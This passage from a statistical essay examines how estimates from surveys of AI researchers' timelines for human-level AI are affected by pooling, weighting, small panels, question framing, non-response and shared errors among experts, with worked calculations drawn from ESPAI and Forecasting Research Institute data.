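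Some milestones should not be pooled. HLMI can't arrive before machines can fold laundry and assemble LEGO, so its estimated date should not be pulled towards the dates for those tasks. Partially pooling HLMI with FAOL wouldn't help either. Both have hundreds of answers, so each estimate would stay very close to its own median and the gap between them would remain.

Another protection is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Efron and Morris tried this with a cap of 0.68 standard errors, which raised Clemente's prediction from .290 to .351, very close to his actual .346. The total error was slightly higher than with full shrinkage, but still about a third of the error from using each player's record alone. In the theorem example, a cap of one standard error would give an estimate of 14.4 years instead of 12.8, which is better but still much too early.

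Comparability is a particular concern when respondents choose which questions to answer. If people tend to skip milestones that seem remote, the milestones with the fewest answers will also be the latest. Partial pooling would then pull the estimates for those milestones towards earlier dates, and the pull would be stronger the more people skipped them.

### Checking with hidden answers

Anyone with the individual answers can test these assumptions on tasks for which many people gave dates. For a task with 125 answers in one framing, the analyst keeps eight at random, hides the other 117, and estimates the task's median in three ways: from the eight answers, from the common mean of the other tasks, and by partial pooling. The analyst then checks which estimate is closest to the median of the hidden answers, and repeats this for every task and many random draws. Efron and Morris's baseball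 test used the same method, with the rest of the season as the hidden data.

If T is 0.25 and the model is right, an estimate from the eight answers alone should typically miss the true median by a factor of about 1.52, compared with 1.65 for the common mean and 1.38 for partial pooling. With 25 answers, partial pooling's advantage over the answers alone should almost disappear, with typical errors of 1.24 and 1.27. The hidden median also has some sampling error, but this adds about the same amount to the errors of all three methods.

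The analyst should also examine the errors task by task, because partial pooling can reduce the average error while making the estimates for a few unusual tasks worse. If the estimates for mathematics tasks are nearly always too early and those for games too late, the two groups need separate means. If partial pooling does worse overall than the eight answers alone, the analyst has probably set T too low or mixed tasks that don't belong together.

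To test the respondent effects, the analyst hides a different set of answers, one of each person's four, and predicts each from other people's answers to the same task, with and without a correction based on that person's other three answers. If the correction doesn't make the predictions more accurate, general optimism is too weak to be useful and the model is better without respondent effects.

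Hiding answers at random simulates a milestone that few people were asked about, but not one that many people saw and skipped. To study the second case, the analyst would need to go back to some of the people who skipped the question and persuade them to answer.

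## Weighting respondents in small or unbalanced panels

If one kind of researcher is less likely to answer a survey and also tends to give earlier dates, the survey's estimated date will be too late. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to each answer from the under-represented group, if they know what share of everyone invited belongs to that group. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The loss is negligible in a survey as large as ESPAI but can be severe in a small panel.

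### Population weights

A respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents belong to a group that makes up half the population. Each of those 40 gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the other 60 gets 50/60, or 0.83. To draw a pooled curve, the analyst multiplies each person's probability by their weight before averaging. To find a weighted median, the analyst sorts the answers and adds up the weights from the earliest answer until they reach half the total.

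The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same sampling error:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 104.2, so the effective sample size is 10,000/104.2, or about 96. The formula assumes that answers vary about as much within one group as within another.

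Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 round of ESPAI. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

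The response rate for Asia, 84% of the average, matters most for dates because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. (AI Impacts gives this rate for that group, while the journal paper gives it for "people in Asia".) Of the 1,609 people in the paper's comparison of HLMI dates by region, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they make up about 46% of the population (39/0.84), so they should get a weight of 1.19 and everyone else 0.88.

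Weighting moves the date earlier because it increases the influence of people who expect HLMI sooner. The Asian-educated group gains about 7.4 percentage points of the total weight, and 7.4% of 11 years is 0.8 years, so the 50% date would move from 2047 to about 2046. The effective sample size falls from 1,609 to 1,573, which makes the confidence interval about 1% wider. AI Impacts agrees on the direction, writing that an unbiased survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky".

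The 84% is an estimate from a sample. If the team could identify the region of nearly everyone it looked up, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 73% to 96%, and the correction would be between 0.2 and 1.6 years. Even a 1.6-year correction is slightly smaller than the sampling error in the HLMI date, which is about 1.7 years either way.

### Weighting for gender

About 10% of the authors are women. If women responded at 66% of the average rate, which is how AI Impacts interprets the figure, they would make up 6.6% of respondents. To correct for this, each woman would get a weight of 1.52 and each man 0.96. With these weights, the 1,714 answers on HLMI have an effective sample size of about 1,682.

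The weights would probably change the date very little. Grace and colleagues report that women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad, but they do not report a difference in dates. Even if women's average probability of HLMI by 2047 differed from men's by 20 percentage points, raising women's share of the weight by 3.4 points would move the pooled probability by only 0.7 points, which is less than a year on the HLMI curve.

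The 66% is also much less certain than the 84%, because it is based on only about 24 women among the 369 respondents and 59 among the 589 non-respondents. Its 95% interval is roughly 42% to 104%, so women may have responded at nearly the same rate as men.

### Choosing the traits

Weighting respondents by a trait corrects a date only if the trait is related both to who responds and to what they answer. If highly cited authors respond less often but give the same dates as everyone else, giving them more weight makes the result less precise without making it more accurate.

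Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count on HLMI dates, but they compared four groups of only 53 to 63 people. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 points, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the difference between two such groups is about 13 points either way. Where the pooled curve rises by 1 point a year, two groups' dates could differ by a decade without the test detecting it.

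Weighting for every trait at once can produce very uneven weights. If the traits' effects on the likelihood of responding multiply, a highly cited woman from Asia who works in industry would count for about four times as much as someone with none of these traits. Surveys often use raking instead of calculating a separate weight for each combination of traits. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the population's gender shares, then its regional shares, and so on, repeating the cycle until all the shares match. Raking requires only the population share for each trait, not for each combination. Many analysts also cap the largest weights, which leaves a small bias but makes the result more stable.

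Weighting cannot correct for a difference between respondents and non-respondents that the survey didn't record. If researchers who enjoy speculating about the future are more likely to respond, and this trait is unrelated to their gender, region and employer, a date weighted by those three traits will contain the same error as the unweighted one.

### When a group has only two members

Suppose a panel of 20 includes only two people from a group that makes up half the population. Each of the two gets a weight of 5, and the other 18 get 0.56 each. The effective sample size falls to 7.2, and two people account for half the total weight. If one of them changes their probability by 40 points, the panel's average moves by 10 points.

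Leaving the panel unweighted could be better. The unweighted average gives the small group 10% of the weight instead of 50%, so the bias in that average is 40% of the difference between the groups' average views. Weighting removes this bias but increases the sampling error. With a standard deviation of 35 points within each group, weighting reduces the expected squared error only if the groups' averages differ by more than 26 points. For the 1,609 ESPAI respondents and their regions, a difference of about 2 points would be enough.

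An analyst can also choose something in between by applying partial pooling to groups of people instead of milestones. This would pull the average of the two respondents towards that of the whole panel before giving their group half the weight. It limits the damage if the two are unusual members of their group, but it also removes some of the difference that the weights were meant to restore. Recruiting more people from the underrepresented group is a better remedy. With ten from each group, the panel of 20 would need no weights and would have its full effective sample size.

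### Giving two questions equal weight

Weights can also balance two versions of a question. When Adamczewski merged the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023, he had 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Pooling them without weights would give HLMI 69% of the influence, only because the survey team had assigned more people to that question. Giving the two questions equal weight avoids this.

Each HLMI answer then has a weight of 1/1,714 and each FAOL answer a weight of 1/774. The weights sum to 2 and their squares sum to about 0.001875, so the effective sample size is 2²/0.001875, or about 2,130, compared with 2,488 actual answers.

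Another way to balance the questions is to draw FAOL answers at random, with replacement, until there are 1,714 of them. The data file would then contain 3,428 rows, but the extra rows would be copies that add no information. An analyst who treated all the rows as separate people would get a confidence interval about 21% too narrow. Unlike weighting, which gives the same balance, redrawing also adds random error because some FAOL respondents happen to be copied more often than others. This reduces the effective sample size to about 1,630.

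Giving the two question wordings equal weight affects the date far more than sampling error does. With equal weights, the average of the two published curves reaches 50% in about 2080. If the answers are merged without weights, the date is about 2068. Weights for gender or region should match population shares, but question wordings have no such shares, so the analyst has to decide how much each wording should count.

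The same calculation applies to the two framings of the HLMI question, but the weights hardly matter there. With 875 answers to one framing and 837 to the other, weighting the framings equally reduces the effective sample size from 1,712 to 1,711.

### Panels of a few dozen people or fewer

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports the results on AI timelines. One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

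| Group | Median date | Published "90% confidence interval" | Number giving a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 | 9 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 | 23 to 24 |
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 | 32 to 34 |

Of the 169 people in the tournament, fewer than 60 estimated when advanced AI would arrive. Forecasters were asked for three years, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but some didn't give all three, so the number of responses varies within a group. The published intervals therefore appear to run from the group's typical 5% date to its typical 95% date. If so, they describe the forecasters' uncertainty about the arrival date, and the label "confidence interval" is misleading.

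The widths of the two published intervals also suggest that they are not sampling intervals. A sampling interval for nine people should be much wider than one for the 23 or 24 experts, but the published intervals are 71 and 68 years wide.

An analyst has to estimate the sampling error separately. If the forecasters' 50% dates were as spread out as the 50% dates for HLMI in ESPAI, the 95% interval for the median would run from about 2047 to 2079 for 33 superforecasters and from about 2033 to 2074 for nine domain experts. The real intervals could be narrower, since months of discussion may have brought their answers closer together. With the individual answers, the analyst could instead use the ranking method, which gives an interval from the second-earliest answer to the second-latest for nine people, and from the 11th-earliest to the 23rd-earliest for 33.

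Even fewer experts answered another tournament question, which asked for the probability that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The Institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, and many more people answered. The tournament medians below include only people who also took part in that survey.

| Group | Median in the tournament | Median in the later survey |
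|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (n = 34) | 3% (n = 78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (n = 10) | 10% (n = 58) |
| Domain experts | 25% (n = 5) | 5% (n = 23) |

The domain experts' median fell from 25% to 5% when the number of answers rose from 5 to 23. The later survey also differed in having no discussion and no reward for accuracy. But the superforecasters' median barely moved under the same new conditions, so a plausible explanation is that the first five domain experts were not typical of AI specialists.

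Bootstrap intervals show that the tournament's extinction forecasts are similarly imprecise. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, with a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10%. The upper end is about 20 times the lower one. For the experts on nuclear and biological risks, the median was 2%, with an interval of 1% to about 4%.

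The width of an interval depends on how much the answers vary as well as on the number of respondents. The intervals for the 88 superforecasters and the 15 specialists in existential risk both span a factor of about seven, so the superforecasters' answers must have been much more spread out in relative terms.

### A panel of 339

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who describe its first three monthly surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. For comparison, the panel also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

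People in AI policy make up 35% of the experts, and computer scientists make up 22%. Weighting the four professions equally would give an effective sample size of about 324. The medians would probably change little, because Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant.

The team deliberately recruited prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of AI experts. If it were, the 95% interval for the median would run from about the 45th to the 55th percentile of the answers. A confidence interval for this panel measures how much the median depends on which individuals joined, assuming that others like them could have joined instead. It does not measure how close the median is to the view of AI researchers in general.

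Murphy and colleagues also divide the total variation in forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). Only the disagreement contributes to sampling error in the panel's average forecast. They graph the 10th to 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts and caution in the caption that these are not confidence intervals.

### Weighting people by their performance

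These weights are all meant to represent a population's opinion accurately. For forecasting, it may be better to give more weight to people who have shown that they can judge uncertain quantities. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed at Delft University of Technology, does this with test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Studies commonly use ten or more questions from the experts' own field.

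For each question, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall in the lowest range 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time, and in the highest range 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often it actually does and measures the mismatch:

mismatch = Σ s ln(s/p)

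Here p is the expected share for each range (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and s is the actual share. With N questions, the analyst multiplies the mismatch by 2N and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so it is near 1 for a close match and near 0 for a poor one.

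Suppose two experts, Dora and Emil, each answer ten test questions. The true answers fall in Dora's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83. Emil's ranges are too narrow, so his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and his score is 0.0018.

The second score measures how informative the answers are, since someone could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. The analyst takes an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers and compares each expert's distribution with an even spread over it. The formula is the one above, with p in place of s and the even spread's share in place of p. If the interval is 0 to 100 years, Dora scores 0.29 with quantiles of 10, 30 and 70 years, and Emil scores 1.77 with quantiles of 25, 30 and 35 years. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the questions.

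An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If these information scores were typical of all their answers, the product would be 0.24 for Dora and 0.003 for Emil, so Dora would have about 99% of the weight. Emil's information score is six times Dora's, but his calibration score is hundreds of times lower. Calibration typically affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores can differ by orders of magnitude and information scores usually can't.

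The analyst may also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst tries several cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities using the resulting weights.

This procedure often leaves most of the weight with a few people. If three members of a panel of ten have 60%, 30% and 10% of the weight and the rest have none, the effective sample size is 2.2. That would be a serious problem in an opinion survey, but it is acceptable in Cooke's model if those three are better forecasters. The case for the method therefore depends on whether experts who score well on the test questions also do well on other questions.

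### Does performance weighting beat equal weights?

*TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 expert panels that had used the classical model. Performance weights generally did better than equal weights on the test questions. However, the same questions had determined the weights, so some advantage would be expected even if the differences between experts were due to luck.

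Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, tried to remove this advantage by leaving out one test question at a time, calculating the weights from the others and using those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting then did not consistently beat equal weights.

Leaving out one question at a time puts performance weighting at a disadvantage, though. Suppose an expert does well on nine questions and very badly on the tenth. Leaving out the tenth raises the expert's score, so the combined forecast gives them more weight on that question than on any other. The effect can be considerable when there are few questions and calibration scores change by large factors.

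Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used larger test sets. For 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, they repeatedly calculated weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 on the questions used to set the weights. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting scoring better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.1%.

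On questions left out of the weighting, the performance-weighted forecasts had a calibration score about 75% as high as that of the equally weighted ones, but a higher combined score because they were about twice as informative. Someone who needs a narrow range may prefer performance weighting despite its slightly worse calibration, but someone planning for an unlikely early arrival of HLMI may prefer the wider range from equal weights.

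### Finding test questions for AI timelines

Applying the classical model to AI timelines requires questions whose answers researchers can't look up and that test the skill needed to date HLMI. Questions about next year's benchmark scores would have clear answers, but someone who is good at predicting those scores may be no better than others at predicting an event decades away, and nobody can check this until the event has happened.

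The outcomes of test questions about AI are also likely to be correlated, but the calibration score treats each question as independent evidence. If a new training method raises scores on ten benchmarks at once, researchers who expected fast progress will look well calibrated on all ten questions, although they were right about only one thing. The weights would then favour optimists in general, or pessimists after a year of slow progress.

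Dates of past milestones have a different drawback. Suppose a survey from 2023 asked about 20 tasks, and AI systems had done eight of them by 2026. Scoring only those eight would reward people who gave early dates for everything, because it would leave out the tasks they expected too soon. The other 12 can be scored only in part. If a task is still out of reach in 2026, a 90% date of 2025 was too early, but it isn't yet known whether a date of 2060 was too late.

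ESPAI respondents also answer too few questions to be weighted by calibration. Each dates only four tasks, and half of the respondents give 10%, 50% and 90% dates. These three dates create four ranges, which should contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the true dates if the person is calibrated. Someone whose four true dates all fall between the 10% and 90% dates, two on each side of the 50% date, gets a calibration score of 0.62. Someone with one true date in each range gets the same score, even though two of the four fall outside the 10% to 90% interval. Adding ten test questions would require each of these respondents to fill in 30 more numbers.

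The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to the method. Its members answer verifiable questions every month and often give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so the analyst could expect a quarter of the true answers to fall in each of the four ranges. However, many questions in its first surveys concern 2030 or 2040 and cannot be scored before then.

Forecasting tournaments already use a simpler kind of performance weighting when they report superforecasters separately. Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. But a good record on short-term political questions may not carry over to AI. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress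 than those who had not. Weighting the public's forecasts by that record would therefore probably not make them consistently earlier or later.

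## Errors that do not shrink as more people answer

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. Four times as many respondents would have halved the sampling error in each date but left the gap between them about the same. A larger sample also doesn't reduce errors caused by who chooses to respond, or by a mistaken belief that most researchers hold.

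### The effect of the framing

The published HLMI date, which combines both framings, was 24 years away. The date was 17 years away under one framing and 34 under the other, so each differs from the combined date by a factor of about 1.41, in opposite directions.

Sampling error can also be written as a factor, which is exp(2.33/√n) with the log-year figures used earlier for HLMI. The 95% interval for a median runs from the estimate divided by this factor to the estimate multiplied by it. The table shows this interval for an estimate of 24 years.

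| n | Factor | 95% interval, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.09 | 11.5 to 50 |
| 45 | 1.42 | 17 to 34 |
| 250 | 1.16 | 21 to 28 |
| 1,714 | 1.06 | 22.7 to 25.4 |

With roughly 45 answers, the 95% interval is as wide as the gap between the framings, and beyond that the choice of framing matters more than which researchers happened to answer. (Using one standard error instead of a 95% interval would put the crossover at about 12 answers.) A typical task in 2016 had perhaps 40 answers, so if framing affected the tasks as strongly as it affected HLMI, the two errors were about equally large. By 2023, framing was clearly the larger source of error.

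If AI Impacts had used only one framing, the headline date would have been 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047. Nobody knows which framing gives the more accurate date. Using both is sensible because their errors may partly cancel, but they won't if both framings push answers in the same direction.

The fixed-years framing produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One plausible reason is that the fixed-probabilities framing requires respondents to name the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely, which assumes there is such a year. Under the fixed-years framing, a sceptic can answer 5% for all three time spans. Respondents may also take the listed spans as hints about what answer is reasonable.

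Wording can change answers by far more than a factor of two. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The median was 5% among those who gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million among those who gave odds after seeing examples of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible to such effects.

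### Why HLMI and FAOL have such different dates

The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2047 and 2116, or 24 and 93 years away. The second interval is almost four times the first, so by the same calculation the difference between the questions outweighs sampling error once each question has about 12 to 16 answers. The gap narrowed slightly in 2024, to 56 years.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. It is a framing effect if the two milestones are the same event, but respondents may think of them as different events. Someone might believe that machines will be able to do each task in a hospital long before they can do the whole job of a surgeon, who has to decide which task comes next and take responsibility for the result. In that case the gap would reflect real beliefs about two different milestones, although the HLMI definition says "every task", which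 arguably includes deciding what to do next.

Only HLMI respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In 2051, the pooled FAOL curve is at 20% and the HLMI curve is a little above 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, FAOL respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disaster blocking full automation by then. In 2110, the curves are at 50% and 80%, which implies a chance of under 40%. The chance that a permanent disruption has already happened can't fall over time, so the disruptions would have to be temporary as well as very likely.

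The order of the questions may better explain why the FAOL and HLMI answers differ. FAOL respondents have just named an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, so they have a hard case in mind when they answer. HLMI respondents get no such prompt and may think of more typical tasks.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving some FAOL respondents the instruction about disruption and others the question without the list of occupations. About 250 people per version would be enough to detect a change that accounted for a third of the gap. More respondents make it possible to measure the effect of the wording, but they don't remove that effect from the published date.

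Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. The answers give a third estimate if progress continues at the same speed. For example, an area that covered 40% of the distance in 10 years would need another 15 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the date for HLMI than to the one for FAOL. This is weak evidence for the earlier date, because the projection covers only the respondent's own area and assumes a constant speed, whereas 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there.

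### A disputed question about 2030

Sometimes it isn't clear which question people were answering. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, when 2030 ended, that each description best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

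Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Frida, an invented panelist, gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose that description, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. This is her best answer because the Institute scores this question by squared error. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 10%. If she misreads the question and enters her own probability, she answers 20%. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question.

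Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI systems handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists could not choose anything slower. The critics argued that this could lead people to treat rapid change as normal. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, that more scenarios would have lengthened the survey, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

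The Institute asked about the panel's votes because it can count them in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It can then score the forecasts and reward accuracy. But the answer mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about other experts.

After the criticism, the Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The report now matches the question asked, but nobody can tell how many respondents answered a different question. The Institute maintains that the problem has no large effect on its main findings, and this was only one of 18 questions. Recruiting more experts would not solve the problem. If all 339 answered and their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would be uncertain by about 2 points either way, which is already less than the 6-point difference between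 Frida's 20% and her 26%.

### How much a little non-response can cost

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to didn't take part. A statistical identity published by Xiao-Li Meng in 2018 shows how far this can move an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who respond, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, including those that non-respondents would have given. ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond and negative if they are less likely. The identity is exact, but calculating ρ for a real survey requires knowing how the non-respondents would have answered.

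A random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's identity gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

m = f/((1 − f)ρ²)

The survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers invited. If we assume a correlation of 0.02 between whether researchers respond and the date they would give, the respondents' average date is about as accurate as the average from a simple random sample of 440 researchers (0.15/(0.85 × 0.02²) ≈ 440).

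To judge whether a correlation as small as 0.02 matters, suppose the population consists of two camps of equal size, one expecting HLMI early and the other late. The table shows the gap between their response rates that would produce each correlation, and the resulting error in the average probability if σ is 35 points.

| ρ | Response rates of the two camps | Error in average probability | Equivalent random sample |
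|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.4% and 14.6% | 0.8 points | 1,765 |
| 0.02 | 15.7% and 14.3% | 1.7 points | 441 |
| 0.05 | 16.8% and 13.2% | 4.2 points | 71 |

Where the pooled HLMI curve rises by 1 point a year, an error of 1.7 points moves the 50% date by 1.7 years. That shift is as large as the margin of sampling error for the 2023 date, and the survey's confidence band doesn't account for this error.

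The number of respondents doesn't appear in Meng's identity. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many people and received ten times as many replies, f would still be 0.15 and the survey would still be worth about 440 random answers. Raising the response rate to 30% would increase that to about 1,070 if the correlation stayed the same. With that correlation, the 2024 round, which had a response rate of 10%, would be worth about 280.

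AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey with one by O'Donovan and others, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. If ρ, the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, were 0.02 in both surveys, the larger one would be about as accurate as a random sample of 104 people. The equivalent random sample for the smaller survey would be more than four times as large.

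The real correlation may be roughly this size. Weighting for whether respondents had studied in Asia moved the HLMI date by about 0.8 years, which by Meng's identity corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 in magnitude. That is the effect of a single trait, and other traits could add to it or cancel it.

### Did the wrong people answer?

Some AI researchers think the ESPAI sample leans towards people who worry about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several of their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many were asked from an "existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning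 researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he found the extinction questions too vague.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply to her survey invitation. She suspects that people who have fewer emails to answer or are more eager to be heard are more likely to respond, which would skew the sample towards junior researchers. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival.

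If people like Dietterich refuse to answer because they doubt that HLMI will ever exist, the published date is too early. Mitchell's explanation implies no obvious bias in the date, unless senior researchers expect HLMI earlier or later than junior ones do.

AI Impacts replies that few people could have decided whether to take part because of their opinions about risk. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the $50 payment gave people with no special interest in the subject a reason to take part. People who looked at the questions and left without answering could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Few people dropped out after they started answering in 2023, although only 73% of respondents finished in 2022.

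AI Impacts agrees that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. However, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal", the highest of five options, about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about these effects little or very little, the median probability given for extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

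That comparison is good evidence that worried researchers did not create the 5% figure. It could miss smaller biases, because so many people answer exactly 5% that the median can stay there while the answers around it shift. It also covers only risk, not dates. A researcher can be excited about AI, expect HLMI within ten years and see little danger in it. If such people were especially keen to take part, the HLMI date would be too early even though the risk figure was unaffected. The equivalent test for dates would compare the HLMI answers of people who had thought a lot about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive with those of people who hadn't. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about that question.

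Refusals like Dietterich's may also be more common than the low drop-out rate suggests, because people can refuse before opening the survey. AI Impacts mentions a very small informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though it considers this unlikely and thinks the effect would be small in any case. These people would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If their average probability of HLMI by 2047 were 20 points lower than everyone else's, the survey's average would be 1.7 points too high, which in Meng's terms corresponds to a correlation of 0.02. If they all gave HLMI no chance by 2047, the average would be about 4 points too high and the date at least 4 years too early. An error of that size wouldn't change the general picture, but it is more than twice the sampling error.

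### Researchers who never received an invitation

AI Impacts invites only people who published at its chosen venues, so its survey would not represent AI experts in general even if everyone invited responded. The 2024 round probably includes too few researchers from the frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems and, according to Portfolio.hu, now publish less at those venues. If this trend continues, the survey will miss more of the people who work on the newest systems each year, and changes in its predicted dates could partly reflect changes in who is eligible.

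When a survey underrepresents a group, the error in the date depends on how far the group's share of the sample falls short and how much its views differ from everyone else's. If frontier researchers made up 10% of the field but only 3% of the sample, and their average probability of HLMI by 2042 were 30 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the pooled probability would be about 2 percentage points too low and the date roughly two years too late.

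Nobody has shown that frontier researchers differ by anything close to 30 points. The heads of several leading companies have predicted human-level AI before 2030, but they have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and their staff may disagree. Industry members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave forecasts similar to those of academics, but only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If their answers were as spread out as those for HLMI, the median of 20 people would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either way, so the panel could easily miss a real difference.

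Mitchell also points out that the six venues leave out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Authors there may have different views, particularly about risk, though it is harder to guess whether they would give earlier or later dates. Collecting more answers from the same venues cannot correct an omission like this, but adding venues can, as AI Impacts tried to do when it went from two to six in 2023.

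### When experts make the same mistake

Even with perfect wording and no non-response, researchers could all give dates that are wrong in the same direction, because they read the same papers, use the same AI systems and follow the same news. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a fourteen-month period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The new date may be more accurate, but a change that large suggests that a few public events can shift many people's forecasts together. If those events misled one researcher, they probably misled others too.

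In 1985, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much such overlap costs. They considered n experts who are equally accurate and whose errors all have the same correlation, r, with each other. An expert's error here is the difference between their estimate and the true value, such as the year in which HLMI really arrives. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

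n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,714 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

By this measure, when r is 0.3, five experts provide more than two-thirds of the accuracy that an unlimited number would. Increasing the number of experts from 100 to 1,714 adds almost nothing.

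The formula follows from splitting each error into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging cancels the individual parts but not the shared one. The correlation r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. For HLMI, the individual part has a standard deviation of about 0.95 log-years. If the typical shared error were a factor of 1.41, as large as the difference between either framing and the combined date, r would be about 0.12. Wording alone could therefore limit the average to the reliability of eight or nine independent answers, however many people answer.

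If r is 0.1, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 log-years. For an estimate of 24 years, that gives a 95% range for the true date of 13 to 45 years away, or 2036 to 2068, however many people answer. If r is 0.3, the range is 2030 to 2104. Both ranges are rough because they assume that the errors follow a bell curve in log-years, but both are far wider than the sampling interval of about 2045 to 2049.

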